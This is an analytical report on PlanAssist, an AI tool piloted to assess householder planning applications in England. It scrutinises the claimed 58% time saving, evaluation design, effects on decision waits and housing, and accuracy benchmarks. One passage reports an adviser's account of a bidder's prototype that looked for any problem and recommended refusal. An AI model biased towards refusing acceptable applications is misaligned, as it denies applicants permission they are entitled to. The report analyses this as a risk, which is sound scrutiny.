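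Housebuilders, like ministers, want faster decisions, but they also stress staffing. The Home Builders Federation's *Planning staff shortages worsen despite Government reforms, further delaying housing delivery* (2026) found that nine in 10 planning departments across England and Wales were short of staff. Housing Today's *New NPPF puts already under-resourced planning teams under further stress* reported an estimate that councils need about 2,660 more planners, up from 2,200 a year earlier. The federation wants long-term funding for permanent staff. The government can reply that it is recruiting as well as buying software, since its October announcement said that government-backed programmes had brought in 420 planners. Urbanist Architecture notes that this figure does not account for planners who left.

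### Where the views conflict

Supporters and sceptics disagree, or would need more evidence to agree, on five questions:

- What does the 58% figure measure? Google DeepMind reports it as a cut in assessment time, but the hours a council can use elsewhere depend on which tasks the figure covers and how long officers spend checking the drafts.
- Does faster assessment shorten the wait for a decision? The developers aim to cut it from eight weeks to four, while UNISON blames delays on a shortage of planners.
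- Are the tool's assessments accurate and even-handed? The ministry expects more consistent decisions, but a tool with a bias would repeat it from case to case.
- Does the planning officer remain the decision-maker? Ministers and professional bodies all want this, but they have not settled how much checking it takes. AI Directory's summary also cites a planning consultant who thought people might have less confidence in a decision if they believed a machine had made it, even with an officer's signature.
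- What happens to residents' influence when people use AI to write objections and councils use it to summarise them? Faculty presents the summaries as a help to officers, while an article in RICS Land Journal, a surveyors' magazine, questions whether the Google tool is a legitimate answer to a flood of AI-written objections.

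## What the 58% figure measures

Google DeepMind and the government describe the 58% differently. In the summary of their October post, Larter and Thacker write that PlanAssist handles routine checks to "reduce householder assessment times by up to 58% across local authorities". According to Osley, the government said the tool had "cut officers' time on key tasks by 58 ...".

The two statements came out together and presumably rest on the same test, but they mean different things. "Householder assessment times" seems to cover everything an officer does to assess an application. "Key tasks" are only an unspecified part of that work. If those tasks were finding policies and writing the report, officers would still spend as long as before on the site visit and on negotiating over a kitchen extension.

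Google DeepMind is more cautious than the government, giving the time reduction as "up to 58%" rather than a flat 58%. That maximum could be for one council, one task, one officer or even one application. Suppose, with invented figures, that the three trial councils cut their times by 58%, 40% and 25%. "Up to 58%" would be accurate, but the average would be 41% and the government's figure would be misleading. If all three councils cut their times by close to 58%, both statements would be fair.

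The title of Blake (2026), *PlanAssist Cuts UK Planning Time by 58% in Pilots*, omits the "up to" that appears in the article. It also refers to planning time in general rather than the time spent assessing householder applications.

The 58% figure measures officers' working time, so it doesn't show that the tool has beaten the government's target of halving the calendar time it takes to get a decision, from eight weeks to four.

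### What is public about the test

The alpha trials began in early May 2026. *Building better planning*, a page from i.AI, still listed the tool as in alpha in early September. The test behind the figure therefore lasted six months at most. MHCLG Digital wanted the alpha phase to show whether the prototype "genuinely delivers value for planning officers", and planned to decide at the end of the summer whether to add more councils. The ministry did add them, so it presumably had some measurements by then.

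In June, Google's *Scaling the UK government's AI vision* called the results so far "early and experimental" and gave no numbers. The developers were still changing the tool, so the 58% could be the figure for the latest version or an average over several versions that worked quite differently.

MHCLG does not appear to have published an evaluation of the alpha trials. The public statements about the figure leave out most of what a reader would need to interpret it:

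- **The tasks.** Nobody has listed the "key tasks". The obvious candidates are the four jobs that Larter and Thacker described in June, from extracting site information to drafting the report.
- **The sample.** The number of officers and applications is unknown, as is the way the councils chose them. Ten straightforward loft conversions would be much weaker evidence than several hundred ordinary cases.
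- **The comparison.** Officers might have assessed similar applications with and without the tool, or the evaluators might have compared the new times with old timesheets or with officers' guesses.
- **The measurement.** It is unclear whether the councils, the ministry or the companies did the timing, and whether they used a clock or a questionnaire.
- **The checking.** An officer has to read the draft, open the citations and correct mistakes. The published wording does not establish whether the 58% is what remained after this work.

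The councils have added little. Barnet's two statements, both from June, describe what the tool might do. Councillor Ross Houston said it "could significantly reduce" the time the council takes to process householder applications, and the council executive Naisha Polaine said it had "the potential to save significant officer time". Dorset does not seem to have published its own result.

Both the supplier and the government have an interest in a good result. Under the draft contract, Google Cloud could lose its later work if the alpha phase showed too little benefit, and ministers have already promised to offer the tool nationally. These interests are a good reason to publish the method behind the 58% figure, though they don't make the figure wrong.

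### Camden's decided applications

Camden has made the most informative public statement about the test. In a freedom of information reply in October 2026, which Osley reported, the council said that none of its officers had yet tried the tool on a live case. Camden had supplied about 100 already decided householder applications to help develop the tool. Live use would not start until the beta phase, which still had no date.

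If Camden contributed to the 58% figure, its officers were almost certainly timed on old or mock applications. The reply does not confirm that the 100 cases were the ones in the timing test, and they may have been used only to build the tool.

Neither Barnet nor Dorset appears to have made a similar statement. The same was probably true there, since all three councils were in the alpha phase and Camden linked live use to the next phase. But a Barnet officer, for example, could have run the prototype alongside a live case without relying on its draft.

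Decided cases are a sensible place to start because no applicant suffers if the prototype makes a mistake. Two officers can also assess the same extension, one with the tool and one without, which is impossible to do cleanly with a live application. The evaluators can then compare the tool's findings with the council's actual report. This kind of test can give a good estimate of how long it takes to turn a complete file into a draft report.

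The 58% figure doesn't measure how long a live case takes, partly because it comes from decided applications, whose files are more complete than new ones. By the time the council had approved the kitchen extension, its file would contain the heritage statement that was missing at first, the neighbour's letter and the amended drawings for the four-metre version. An officer who received all of this at once would not have to chase the owner, wait for comments, negotiate a smaller extension or repeat the checks on new drawings. Some of that work would take just as long with the tool, so leaving it out makes the percentage saving look bigger.

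Officers may also check a draft less carefully when testing the tool on an old case than they would in ordinary work, and so finish sooner. An officer who signs off a real report may have to defend it at appeal or in court, but nothing happens if an officer in a test skims the draft and misses a wrong measurement.

A test on old cases might also understate the saving. Officers using a prototype for the first time are slow, and they may double-check everything because they don't yet know where it makes mistakes. They might work faster after a few months. Without data from live use, it's hard to guess which effect is larger, though I expect the tidy files to matter most in cases that needed amendments.

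### From key tasks to a whole case

How much a 58% cut is worth depends on how much of the case it applies to. If the timed tasks take up a share *s* of the officer's hours, the tool cuts them by a fraction *r*, and checking that nobody counted takes up a share *c* of the original hours, then

saving on the whole case = *s* × *r* − *c*

In a hypothetical example, an officer spends five hours on a householder application, three of them on the timed tasks. A 58% cut to those three hours saves about 1 hour 44 minutes, or 35% of the total. If the officer then spends half an hour checking the tool's work, and the test did not count that time, the saving falls to about 1 hour 14 minutes, or 25%.

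The result changes a lot with the share of work that the test covered. The table uses the same invented five-hour case.

| Share of hours on the timed tasks | Saving if the 58% already includes checking | Saving after 30 minutes of uncounted checking |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 7% |
| 60% | 35% | 25% |
| 90% | 52% | 42% |

If 58% was the best result and a typical one was 40%, the middle row would fall to 24%, or to 14% after accounting for checking time that wasn't counted. That would still help a busy council, but it would free far less time for work on housing estates than the headline suggests.

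A planning tool from Greater Cambridge shows how much the percentage of time saved on one task can exceed the percentage saved on the whole job. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that PlanAI, which summarises responses to consultations on local plans, cut the time for analysing them from around 18.5 hours to about 16 minutes. That is a cut of nearly 99%. But according to *Greater Cambridge Shared Planning*, a case study of the project, officers still read every comment, and they save the time they would have spent producing a summary. If reading the comments took another ten hours (again an invented figure), the whole job would fall from 28.5 hours to a little over ten, a cut of 64%.

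The same issue arises when PlanAssist summarises neighbours' letters. If the officer still reads the letter about the dark dining room, the tool saves only the few minutes that summarising it would have taken.

### Compared with what?

The 58% figure also depends on the baseline used. In 2025, Medway, Camden, Barnet and Lambeth tested two earlier products that lacked PlanAssist's AI agents. PlanX guides applicants through an application, and the Back Office Planning System (BOPS) helps officers process it. MHCLG reported that the two products cut the time spent validating and assessing householder applications by 40%, a saving of 35 minutes per application in Lambeth.

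If the 40% holds for Lambeth, validation and assessment there took only about 88 minutes to begin with, and a 58% cut would save 51 minutes. Across a year's 151,900 householder decisions, that would be about 130,000 hours, less than half of what a saving of two hours per case would give. Duncan Brown estimated at the TPXimpact forum that assessing an application takes six and a half days, though he may have had larger schemes in mind or counted waiting time. A 58% cut from that baseline would save nearly four days, so the time saved depends heavily on which kind of baseline the PlanAssist test used.

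Two of the three PlanAssist trial councils, Camden and Barnet, had also taken part in the 2025 pilots, so it matters whether the evaluators compared PlanAssist with officers' old methods or with the newer software, PlanX and BOPS. A hypothetical case might take 100 minutes by the old method, 60 minutes with PlanX and BOPS, and 42 minutes with PlanAssist. PlanAssist would then cut the time by 58% compared with the old method, but by only 30% for a council already using PlanX and BOPS.

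The same comparison makes the 58% fairly plausible. If simpler software can save 40% of the time on validation and assessment, a tool that also reads drawings and drafts the report could well save more on similar tasks. How far that saving extends to the rest of the officer's work is doubtful.

### Why the method of timing matters

Two government evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Excel and other office software, show that results can depend heavily on how evaluators measure time. Both covered trials from October to December 2024 and appeared in 2025.

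The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* covered 20,000 staff in 12 government organisations. It found an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a 7.4-hour working day, based on users' own estimates. To estimate time saved, people have to remember how long a task took and imagine how long it would have taken without the software. They may also forget time spent rewriting prompts or correcting drafts.

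The Department for Business and Trade gave Copilot to about 1,000 staff, and most users were satisfied. Besides using diaries and interviews, the evaluators watched people do set tasks with and without Copilot, timed them and judged the quality of their work. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than people without it. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive.

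The two studies covered different questions and different people, so they don't flatly contradict each other. Someone can save 26 minutes a day on emails and summaries while losing time on a spreadsheet. But a survey alone would probably have missed the poorer slides, which somebody might later have had to fix. An average across all tasks would also have hidden that the software made one of them slower.

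The 58% cut would be strong evidence that PlanAssist saves a lot of time if observers had timed officers from opening the file to producing a report of acceptable quality. If the figure came from a questionnaire, it would mainly show that officers liked the tool. A comparison of the software's running time with an officer's usual drafting time would be even weaker evidence, because it would leave out the time officers spend checking the output.

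### A test that would settle it

The best test would use live applications in the 12 new councils, after officers had practised with the tool for a few weeks. After validating each householder application, the council would assign it at random to an officer using PlanAssist or to one using the council's existing software. Random assignment stops officers from giving the tool only the easy cases. Each officer should handle some applications with each method, so that differences in officers' speed don't favour either one.

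Officers would record all their working time on the case up to sign-off, including the site visit, correcting the draft and repeating the checks after amendments. They would leave out time spent waiting for comments. If an officer gave up on a bad draft and wrote the report from scratch, the case would still count in the PlanAssist group, because dealing with bad drafts is part of using the tool. Reviewers would check the quality of the reports without knowing which ones began as AI drafts.

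Some spillover is likely. An officer might copy a useful paragraph from a PlanAssist report into one written without the tool, which would make PlanAssist's advantage look smaller. The councils could instead randomise by officer or by month, but they would then need more cases.

The number of cases is manageable. A standard formula for the size of each group is

*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*v* / *d*)²

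where *v* is how much times vary between cases (the standard deviation as a share of the average) and *d* is the smallest cut worth detecting. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real cut of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If *v* is 0.6, which is only an assumption, detecting a 20% cut takes about 140 cases in each group, or 280 in all. A true cut of 58% would show up with fewer than 20 in each group.

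An average council decides about 40 householder applications a month, so the 12 newcomers together would have enough cases within about a month to detect a 20% cut overall. Detecting the same cut at a single council would take about seven months. Differences between officers would increase the number of cases needed, but even a test several times larger could finish before the government is due to offer the tool nationally.

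If live use has to wait for the beta phase, the ministry could run a smaller test now on cases that have already been decided. It would need applications the developers had never seen, with the original officer report removed and the documents released in the order they first arrived. Two officers would assess each case, one with the tool and one without, and would swap roles for the next case. For the kitchen extension, both would start with the five-metre drawings and receive the four-metre version only after asking for changes.

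## Whether faster assessment shortens the wait for a decision

The government wants PlanAssist to halve the time a householder application takes, from eight weeks to four "in an average case", according to its June press release, *AI tool to slash planning decision times*. In the longer term, MHCLG Digital hopes for "near instant processing" of routine decisions. Both goals are for decision time, the calendar time from a valid application to a decision. Google describes the 58% figure as a cut in assessment time, the average time officers spend on householder assessment tasks, Urbanist Architecture reports.

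Much faster assessment may barely shorten the wait for a decision. If an officer works for five hours on a case that takes eight weeks, removing that work would bring the decision forward by less than a day. Most of the eight weeks is spent waiting for neighbours to comment, for the owner to send new drawings or for the officer to get to the application. PlanAssist can bring the total close to four weeks only if it greatly shortens the wait for the officer.

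### How long decisions take now

Eight weeks is the legal time limit, but it may not be the average. *Planning applications in England* gives no average decision time. It reports that councils decided 93% of householder applications on time in the year to March 2026, though "on time" includes cases where the applicant agreed to wait longer than eight weeks.

The release doesn't show how many householder decisions relied on such an agreement, but it does show this for the "other" category, probably about seven in ten of which are householder applications. Between January and March 2026, councils decided 56% of "other" applications within the statutory eight weeks. Another 34% counted as on time because of an agreement, bringing the on-time total to 90%.

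The 56% may slightly understate the share of "other" decisions made within eight weeks, because it seems to leave out every case with an agreement, even those decided in that time. The figures for major developments suggest this. Of those decisions, 23% had no agreement, and councils made 81% of that group within the limit. That works out to 19% of all major decisions, the same share that the release reports as meeting the statutory period. So at least half of "other" decisions take eight weeks or less, although some very slow cases could pull the average above eight weeks.

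The share of "other" decisions that councils made within the statutory period also varied widely, from 11% to 96% excluding outliers. Councils near the top of that range have much less delay to remove than those near the bottom.

An applicant may agree to wait longer even when the council isn't slow. The owner of the kitchen extension might accept two more weeks to redraw the plans and get permission instead of a refusal. If an evaluation counted every such agreement as a failure, councils could improve their results by refusing applications quickly.

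None of these figures includes the time before an application becomes valid. If the heritage statement is missing, the owner may lose a week before the eight weeks start. According to i.AI's *Building better planning*, modern digital planning software has reduced invalid applications by 60%. The government is also consulting until 30 December 2026 on a mandatory data standard, which MHCLG Digital expects to help check that applications are complete on submission. PlanAssist's checks for gaps could help too. Saving a week at this stage would shorten the owner's wait, but official decision times would not include it.

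### Where the eight weeks go

The table divides an eight-week decision on the kitchen extension into stages. The lengths are invented, except the legal minimum of three weeks for comments. The last column assumes that PlanAssist cuts the wait for the officer from 2 weeks to 0.4, as in the queueing model below.

| Stage | Mainly what kind of time | Weeks now | Weeks with PlanAssist |
|---|---|---|---|
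| Council registers the application and sends letters | Queue | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbours and consultees comment | Fixed wait | 3 | 3 |
| Officer reaches the case and assesses it | Queue, plus a few hours' work | 2 | 0.4 |
| Owner redraws the plans | Wait for the owner | 1 | 1 |
| Senior officer signs off the report | Queue | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 8 | 6.4 |

The site visit can take place during the comment period, and a prompt reply from the council's conservation officer can arrive in that time too. A late reply would lengthen the wait for a decision, and PlanAssist can't make another department answer sooner.

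To reach four weeks, the council would have to fit everything outside the comment period into one week. That is possible for an extension that nobody disputes. The officer could visit the site and draft the report while neighbours are still commenting, then take account of their comments and finish it when the period closes.

The kitchen extension is a harder case because the owner has to redraw it, but PlanAssist might still save time by finding the problem earlier. If it flags on the first day that the wall crosses the 45-degree line, the officer can ask for new drawings during the comment period instead of two weeks after it. Redrawing the plans still takes the owner a week, but that week no longer adds to the total wait. If the council has to consult the neighbours again, that could use up some of the time saved.

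The law gives neighbours 21 days to comment, and better software can't shorten that period. DSIT therefore excluded the consultation and the site visit from the target in its tender, but this exclusion isn't in the June press release. If the four-week target excludes a three-week consultation, PlanAssist could meet it while the owner still waits seven weeks. A "near instant" decision would also have to wait until comments close, unless ministers changed the consultation rules.

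### Why a small saving can shorten a queue

The best argument that PlanAssist will speed up decisions comes from the way queues behave. In a simplified model, one officer can finish 10 cases a week and receives 9.5 on average. Cases arrive at random, some take much longer than others, and the officer deals with them in order. The average wait in weeks, from joining the queue to the end of the assessment, is

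wait = 1 / (capacity − new cases per week)

which gives 1 / (10 − 9.5) = 2 weeks. The officer has enough time on average, but a busy week or a difficult case creates a backlog. With room for only half an extra case a week, the officer clears it slowly. If PlanAssist raises the officer's capacity to 12 cases a week, the wait falls to 1 / (12 − 9.5) = 0.4 weeks, or two working days.

Going from 10 cases to 12 requires cutting the work on each case by only 17%, but in the model it shortens the wait by 80%. So the tool could shorten queues a lot even if it saves far less than 58% on a whole case.

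| Situation | Capacity per week | New cases per week | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 9.5 | 2 weeks |
| PlanAssist, with all the saved time spent on householder cases | 12 | 9.5 | 0.4 weeks |
| PlanAssist, with half the saved time moved to other work | 11 | 9.5 | 0.7 weeks |
| PlanAssist, with all the saved time moved to other work | 10 | 9.5 | 2 weeks |
| No PlanAssist, but 8% fewer applications | 10 | 8.7 | 0.8 weeks |
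| No PlanAssist, and a tenth of capacity lost to vacancies | 9 | 9.5 | Backlog keeps growing |
| PlanAssist, with the same vacancies | 10.8 | 9.5 | 0.8 weeks |

Supporters promise both faster householder decisions and more officer time for large schemes. A council can't spend the same hour on both, but in the model it could move half the saved time to other work and still get most of the reduction in the wait.

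Real officers handle many cases at once and hurry those close to a deadline, and managers move staff when a backlog builds up. The model's estimate of the gain is therefore probably too high for a typical council. Councils whose officers already have spare time would also gain little. With a capacity of 15 cases a week, the starting wait would be less than one working day.

Official statistics show a substantial backlog, but not how much of it is waiting for an officer. Councils had 107,500 applications on hand at the start of January 2026 and 114,600 at the end of March. Under Little's law, the average time in a system equals the number of cases in it divided by the number leaving each week. About 5,600 applications a week left the system that quarter through decisions or withdrawals, so the average time was roughly 20 weeks. This estimate covers every type of application, including large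 housing schemes and stalled cases, so the average for householder applications is probably much lower.

Demand is falling as well. Planning Portal (2026) reported that householder submissions in July were 8% lower than a year earlier. In the model, a fall of that size shortens waits by about three-quarters as much as PlanAssist does. Councils may therefore see shorter waits in 2027 even if the tool saves them very little time.

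### Staff shortages

UNISON blames delays on a lack of planners, while ministers blame paperwork. In the queueing model, both are capacity problems, because hiring staff and cutting the work on each case both raise capacity. With one in ten posts vacant, as UNISON found, the model's backlog would grow without limit. Using PlanAssist would be enough to stop that growth.

A survey by the engineering firm AtkinsRéalis supports the view that capacity matters. Eichler (2026), in *Resource shortages blamed for planning delays*, reported in November that 69% of respondents blamed a lack of resources in planning authorities, despite a recent influx of new planners. Delays by statutory consultees, the bodies that councils must consult on some applications, came next at 57%, followed by inconsistent decisions (44%), incomplete or poor applications (39%) and complex assessments (33%).

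These percentages add up to far more than 100%, so respondents evidently chose several causes, and the 69% doesn't show that resources are the main one. The survey also measured opinions rather than delays, and its questions about investment suggest that respondents were thinking of projects larger than kitchen extensions. AtkinsRéalis recommends using more digital tools, but also more planning skills, standard national templates and changes to consultation.

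Still, the list is a useful guide to what the tool could change. PlanAssist could help a council's existing staff handle more applications and catch incomplete ones sooner, but it would not make consultees reply on time.

### Would the saved time produce more homes?

The government links PlanAssist to its target of building 1.5 million homes in this Parliament. Householder applications normally add no homes, so the argument is that officers will spend the time saved on housing schemes.

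The time that could be saved depends on how much of the planning work is householder cases. These made up 51% of decisions in the year to March 2026 and 49% in the final quarter of that year, rather than the nearly 70% of applications that the government claims.

MHCLG Digital's figure of around 70% is for workload, which the statistics don't measure. If householder applications made up 51% of cases but took 70% of officers' hours, the average one would take 2.2 times as long as the average of all other cases, including housing estates. That is hard to believe, unless the 70% figure also counts other small applications.

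The saving could still be useful. At Lambeth's earlier pace, a 58% cut would free 130,000 hours a year. Councils made 37,200 decisions on residential developments in the year to March 2026, so the freed hours would give officers another three and a half hours for each. Councils approved 3,600 major residential schemes in the same year. If all the freed hours went to major schemes, each would get at most 36 hours, or about a week of one officer's time.

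An extra week of officer time could help a scheme that is waiting for someone to read its documents, but it would help less with one held up by a dispute over who pays for a new road junction. The officers who handle loft conversions may also lack the experience to assess a large housing estate.

Once permission is granted, the pace of construction depends on builders. Oliver Letwin's 2018 review for the government concluded that the main limit on how fast builders worked on large sites was how many homes they could sell without lowering local prices. Builders also need finance, workers and materials, which a faster planning decision does not provide.

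The number of homes in planning applications was rising before the PlanAssist trials began. *Planning applications in England* reports that outline applications in 2025 proposed 206,000 homes, up 54% on 2024. Badii, Datta and Kulka (2026), in *Improving the Accuracy of Housing Supply Data from Planning Applications*, found an increase of 107% after the government changed national planning policy in December 2024. Their series treats repeat applications differently from the ministry's, and they warn that the increase alone doesn't show that the policy change caused it. Either way, more homes would probably get permission in 2026 and 2027 without PlanAssist.

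The shortfall against the government's housebuilding target also looks far too large for a tool like this to close. Miller (2026), writing for the consultancy SEC Newgate, mentioned reports that the government could miss the target by as much as 40%, or 600,000 homes. PlanAssist may well speed up some housing decisions, but there is no good evidence yet that it will lead to more homes.

### The change to planning committees

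On the day the government announced the larger PlanAssist trial, it changed who decides planning applications. The National Scheme of Delegation, which began on 31 October 2026, requires councils to have officers decide householder applications. Quinn notes that even 1,000 objections can't send one to a committee of councillors. Retrospective applications, for work the owner has already done, can still go to committee.

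An application that no longer has to wait for a committee meeting should get a decision sooner, whether or not the officer uses AI. MHCLG expects the scheme to shorten decision times and save councils money (*Explanatory Memorandum*, 2026).

Ending committee decisions on householder applications probably has only a small direct effect on the average wait, because officers already made 96% of all planning decisions. If 2% of householder applications used to go to committee and each waited five extra weeks, the change would shorten the average wait by 0.1 weeks, or less than a day. If a council used to send 10% to committee, the average would fall by half a week. Officers would also have fewer committee reports to write and meetings to attend, which could shorten the wait for other applicants.

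Simply comparing decision times before and after November 2026 would therefore attribute some of the delegation scheme's effects to PlanAssist. The comparison would also include the effects of the fall in applications, the 420 new planners and the planning fee rise due in December, which may have led some owners to apply early.

Comparing councils would avoid most of this problem, because the delegation scheme started everywhere on the same day. If average waits fell from 8 weeks to 6.5 in councils with PlanAssist, and from 8 to 7.5 in similar councils without it, the tool's effect would be about one week. According to Urbanist Architecture, the new councils will join in three groups for a 12-month beta phase on live applications, so those that start later could serve as a comparison for those that start first.

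Testing whether PlanAssist shortens the wait for a decision requires a different method from the one that would best measure working time. If a council randomly assigns cases to officers with and without PlanAssist, the hours saved on one group of cases can shorten the queue for both, so the test would understate how much the tool shortens the wait. Evaluators should instead compare whole councils and count the full calendar time of every case, including those with an agreed extension.

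The ministry plans to monitor the delegation scheme mainly by tracking which cases reach committee, how often councillors overrule officers, and appeals. The government must publish a review by 31 October 2028, ten months after its deadline for offering PlanAssist to every council. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, wants the review in 2027 because it fears the scheme will weaken local democracy (Eichler, 2026, *LGA urges earlier review of planning rules over democratic concerns*). An earlier review that also measured decision times would help councils judge how much of any improvement came from PlanAssist before they decide whether to adopt it.

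## Whether the tool's assessments are accurate and even-handed

Google DeepMind, Faculty and MHCLG do not appear to have published an accuracy figure for PlanAssist. Maltby and Leow describe its policy checks but give no error rate, and Larter and Thacker quantify only the time saved. DSIT also does not seem to have released the bidders' scores on the tender's 60 test cases, which would be a useful starting point.

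### What would count as an error

The tool could make at least five kinds of mistake in assessing the kitchen extension, and the officer would notice some much more easily than others.

| Error | Example | Would the officer notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed constraint | The tool finds the conservation area but not a protected tree next door | Probably not from the draft, though perhaps on the site visit |
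| Misread drawing | It reads the depth as three metres instead of five | Yes, on opening the floor plan |
| Wrong or outdated policy | It applies old design guidance that lacks the 45-degree guideline | Only if the officer knows the current version |
| Invented citation | It cites a local plan policy that does not exist | Yes, on trying to open it |
| Poor weighing | It treats crossing the 45-degree line as an automatic refusal and ignores the three-metre extension the owner could build anyway | Only by thinking the case through again |

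The Local Government Association's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* notes that some AI-written planning comments sent to English councils cite made-up policy or case law. A tool that links each finding to a stored document should make this error rarer and easier to catch.

Outdated policy is harder to spot because the link opens a real document. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) lists dependence on up-to-date codes among the main risks of a similar permit tool in Seattle. RICS Land Journal points out that language models sound authoritative whether or not they are right, so a draft's wording won't alert officers to errors. It is also unclear whether busy officers would make the necessary checks.

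Wrong approvals are also less likely to be discovered than wrong refusals, because neighbours can't appeal against an approval. A council that judged the tool by appeal results would therefore miss most cases where the tool was too lenient.

### Why agreement with past decisions is a weak test

The simplest accuracy test would compare the tool's recommendations with what councils decided. *Reasoning Is All You Need for Urban Planning AI* (2025) proposes measuring agreement with human planners, but only alongside other criteria, such as whether the reasoning is coherent and whether non-experts can understand it.

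Agreement with past decisions is not enough to show that the tool is accurate. Councils approve 90% of householder applications, so software that approved every one would match 90% of past decisions. The problem is much the same for other types of application, since councils granted 87% of all applications in early 2026, according to the *Planning Application Statistics January to March 2026 factsheet*.

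Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected from chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The table applies it to two hypothetical tools and 100 past cases, of which the council approved 90 and refused 10.

| Tool | Agreement | Refusals matched | Approved cases it would refuse | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
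| Approves everything | 90% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 0 |
| Finds every refusal but is too strict | 90% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 90 | 0.62 |

Both tools score 90%, but one is useless and the other would reject ten applications that the council approved. An evaluation needs to report those two kinds of mistake separately.

Even a good statistic wouldn't show that the past decisions were correct. The Planning Inspectorate's *Is your appeal decision written in the stars* (2026) reports that inspectors allowed 30% of the 9,522 appeals they decided from written evidence in 2025/26. The consultancy Gapsense analysed 70,942 appeals from 2021 to 2025 and found that inspectors had overturned 31.1% of refusals, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Research finds significant variation in planning decisions being overturned after council refusal*. Neither figure is specific to householder cases. The error rate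 for all refusals is probably lower, because owners are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

Councils sometimes repeatedly interpret a policy in a way that inspectors consider wrong. Digital Planning Directory's *The Evidence Loop* describes one district's policy on combined homes and workplaces, which appears in more than 100 inspector arguments, and over 75% of the appeals were allowed. A tool that learned from that council's refusals would repeat an interpretation that inspectors usually reject.

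Amendments can also make it misleading to compare the tool's recommendation with the final decision. If a tester gave the tool the original five-metre drawings of the kitchen extension and it recommended refusal, a simple comparison with the final approval would count this as an error, even though the officer had also thought five metres was too much.

In a better test, several officers would assess each case independently, without seeing the original decision. If they agreed with each other 85% of the time, a tool that agreed with them as often would be about as reliable as another officer. The cases would have to be new to the developers, which rules out the hundred or so that Camden supplied.

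### The prototype that looked for a reason to refuse

Mike Kiely had been commissioned as an adviser by the bidder whose prototype he criticised at the London Assembly. Osley reports that the prototype had processed three or four applications, using data that Kiely thought came from Islington and Camden. Kiely said its "personality" was to look for a problem and refuse permission if it found one. When he raised this, the firm replied, "Oh, it will learn."

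Kiely did not name the firm or suggest that the prototype was PlanAssist, so his account is not evidence that PlanAssist has the same fault. Three or four cases are also too few to estimate a refusal rate. But Kiely was describing the software's reasoning, and an experienced planner can recognise a pattern in it from a few reports.

A model could acquire this leaning without anybody intending it. Suppose a tool makes 20 separate policy checks on an extension that complies with every policy, and each check wrongly reports a conflict 2% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false conflict is

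1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

A tool that recommended refusal whenever it found a conflict would turn down a third of acceptable extensions, even if each check was 98% accurate. It would also apply the wrong legal test, because a scheme can conflict with one policy and still comply with the development plan as a whole.

The examples developers use could have a similar effect. Councils have to give full reasons for a refusal, while a report on an uncontroversial approval may cover the neighbour's light in one sentence, so refusals give a model more to imitate. Developers may also use equal numbers of approvals and refusals so that the model has enough of each to learn from. If the model then gave a borderline case a 50% chance of refusal, the true chance would be only 10%, because refusals are much rarer in practice.

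The firm was too optimistic in its reply if it meant the problem would go away with use. A language model doesn't normally change because people use it. Developers have to rewrite its instructions or retrain it, and they need reliable corrections to do that. If an officer signs off a doubtful refusal, the developers may count it as a success.

A tool's developers could also make it too lenient. If they tuned it only to match past decisions, it could get most of them right by approving almost everything, which would harm neighbours.

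### How similar AI systems perform

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests which parts of the job are difficult. None of these studies tested PlanAssist, and most tested models without the document search and other software that a planning tool can add.

Reading text is the easiest part of interpreting a drawing for AI models. *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 192 questions about 21 architectural and engineering drawings. The top models read text correctly in 70% to 95% of cases, but scored between 60% and the high 70s on questions about where things were in relation to each other. Gemini 3 did best overall.

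The same study tested how well the models could count features on 120 floor plans. Gemini 3 Pro again did best, but it counted the doors exactly right on only 39% of plans and the windows on 34%. It counted the bedrooms exactly right on 89%, probably because plans often label them in words.

An officer assessing an extension seldom needs to know the number of doors, and a model failed a plan if it miscounted a single window. The weaker results on position matter more for PlanAssist, because the 45-degree test depends on where the neighbour's window is. The researchers also chose clear drawings and showed the models one image at a time, whereas a householder application may include several sheets that the officer has to compare.

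A model can read every number correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. *MMArch* (Du, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,212 questions that required them to combine evidence from figures in research papers with a professional principle. GPT-5.5 scored 52% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 42%, while a panel of architects and engineers scored 95%. In 36% of the failures, the model had extracted the right quantities but combined them wrongly. One model left out a term and got 60 mm instead of 80 mm.

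PlanAssist would make an equivalent mistake with the kitchen extension if it correctly read both the three-metre wall and the half-metre drop in the garden, then assessed the neighbour's light as if the wall were only three metres high. The officer might check both numbers and still miss the mistake. But 42% is a poor estimate of how often PlanAssist would be right, because Du and colleagues deliberately removed questions that a test model could usually answer, and load curves from engineering papers have little in common with a plan of a kitchen.

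Models also do worse when they have to write an answer instead of choosing one. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (2026) tested 12 models on Hong Kong's fire safety code, using questions in the style of a professional exam. The proprietary models scored about 80% to 90% on multiple-choice questions. On open questions, human experts rated the models' accuracy at around 50% to 70%, and most answers had major problems. Drafting an officer report is more like answering the open questions. It may also involve vaguer rules, since a fire code is usually more precise than a policy against "unacceptable" loss of light.

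AI models are particularly weak on local planning rules. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assessed 25 models on planning knowledge, using automated scoring and a panel of experts. The models were stronger on broad analysis than on factual recall or on judgements that combined several considerations. They sometimes invented regulations and had trouble interpreting local rules. Giving PlanAssist the text of the local plan should prevent many invented regulations, but the tool would still have to interpret the text.

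*Place Matters* (2025) found that models often disagree about which rule applies. It compared three models on everyday legal problems in places that included London and Los Angeles. All three named the same law about 40% of the time, but the same provision only 8% of the time. More than one provision can be relevant, so some of the differing answers may have been equally good. Still, the councils should repeat their tests whenever Google changes the model behind PlanAssist, because a new version might cite different policies for the same planning application.

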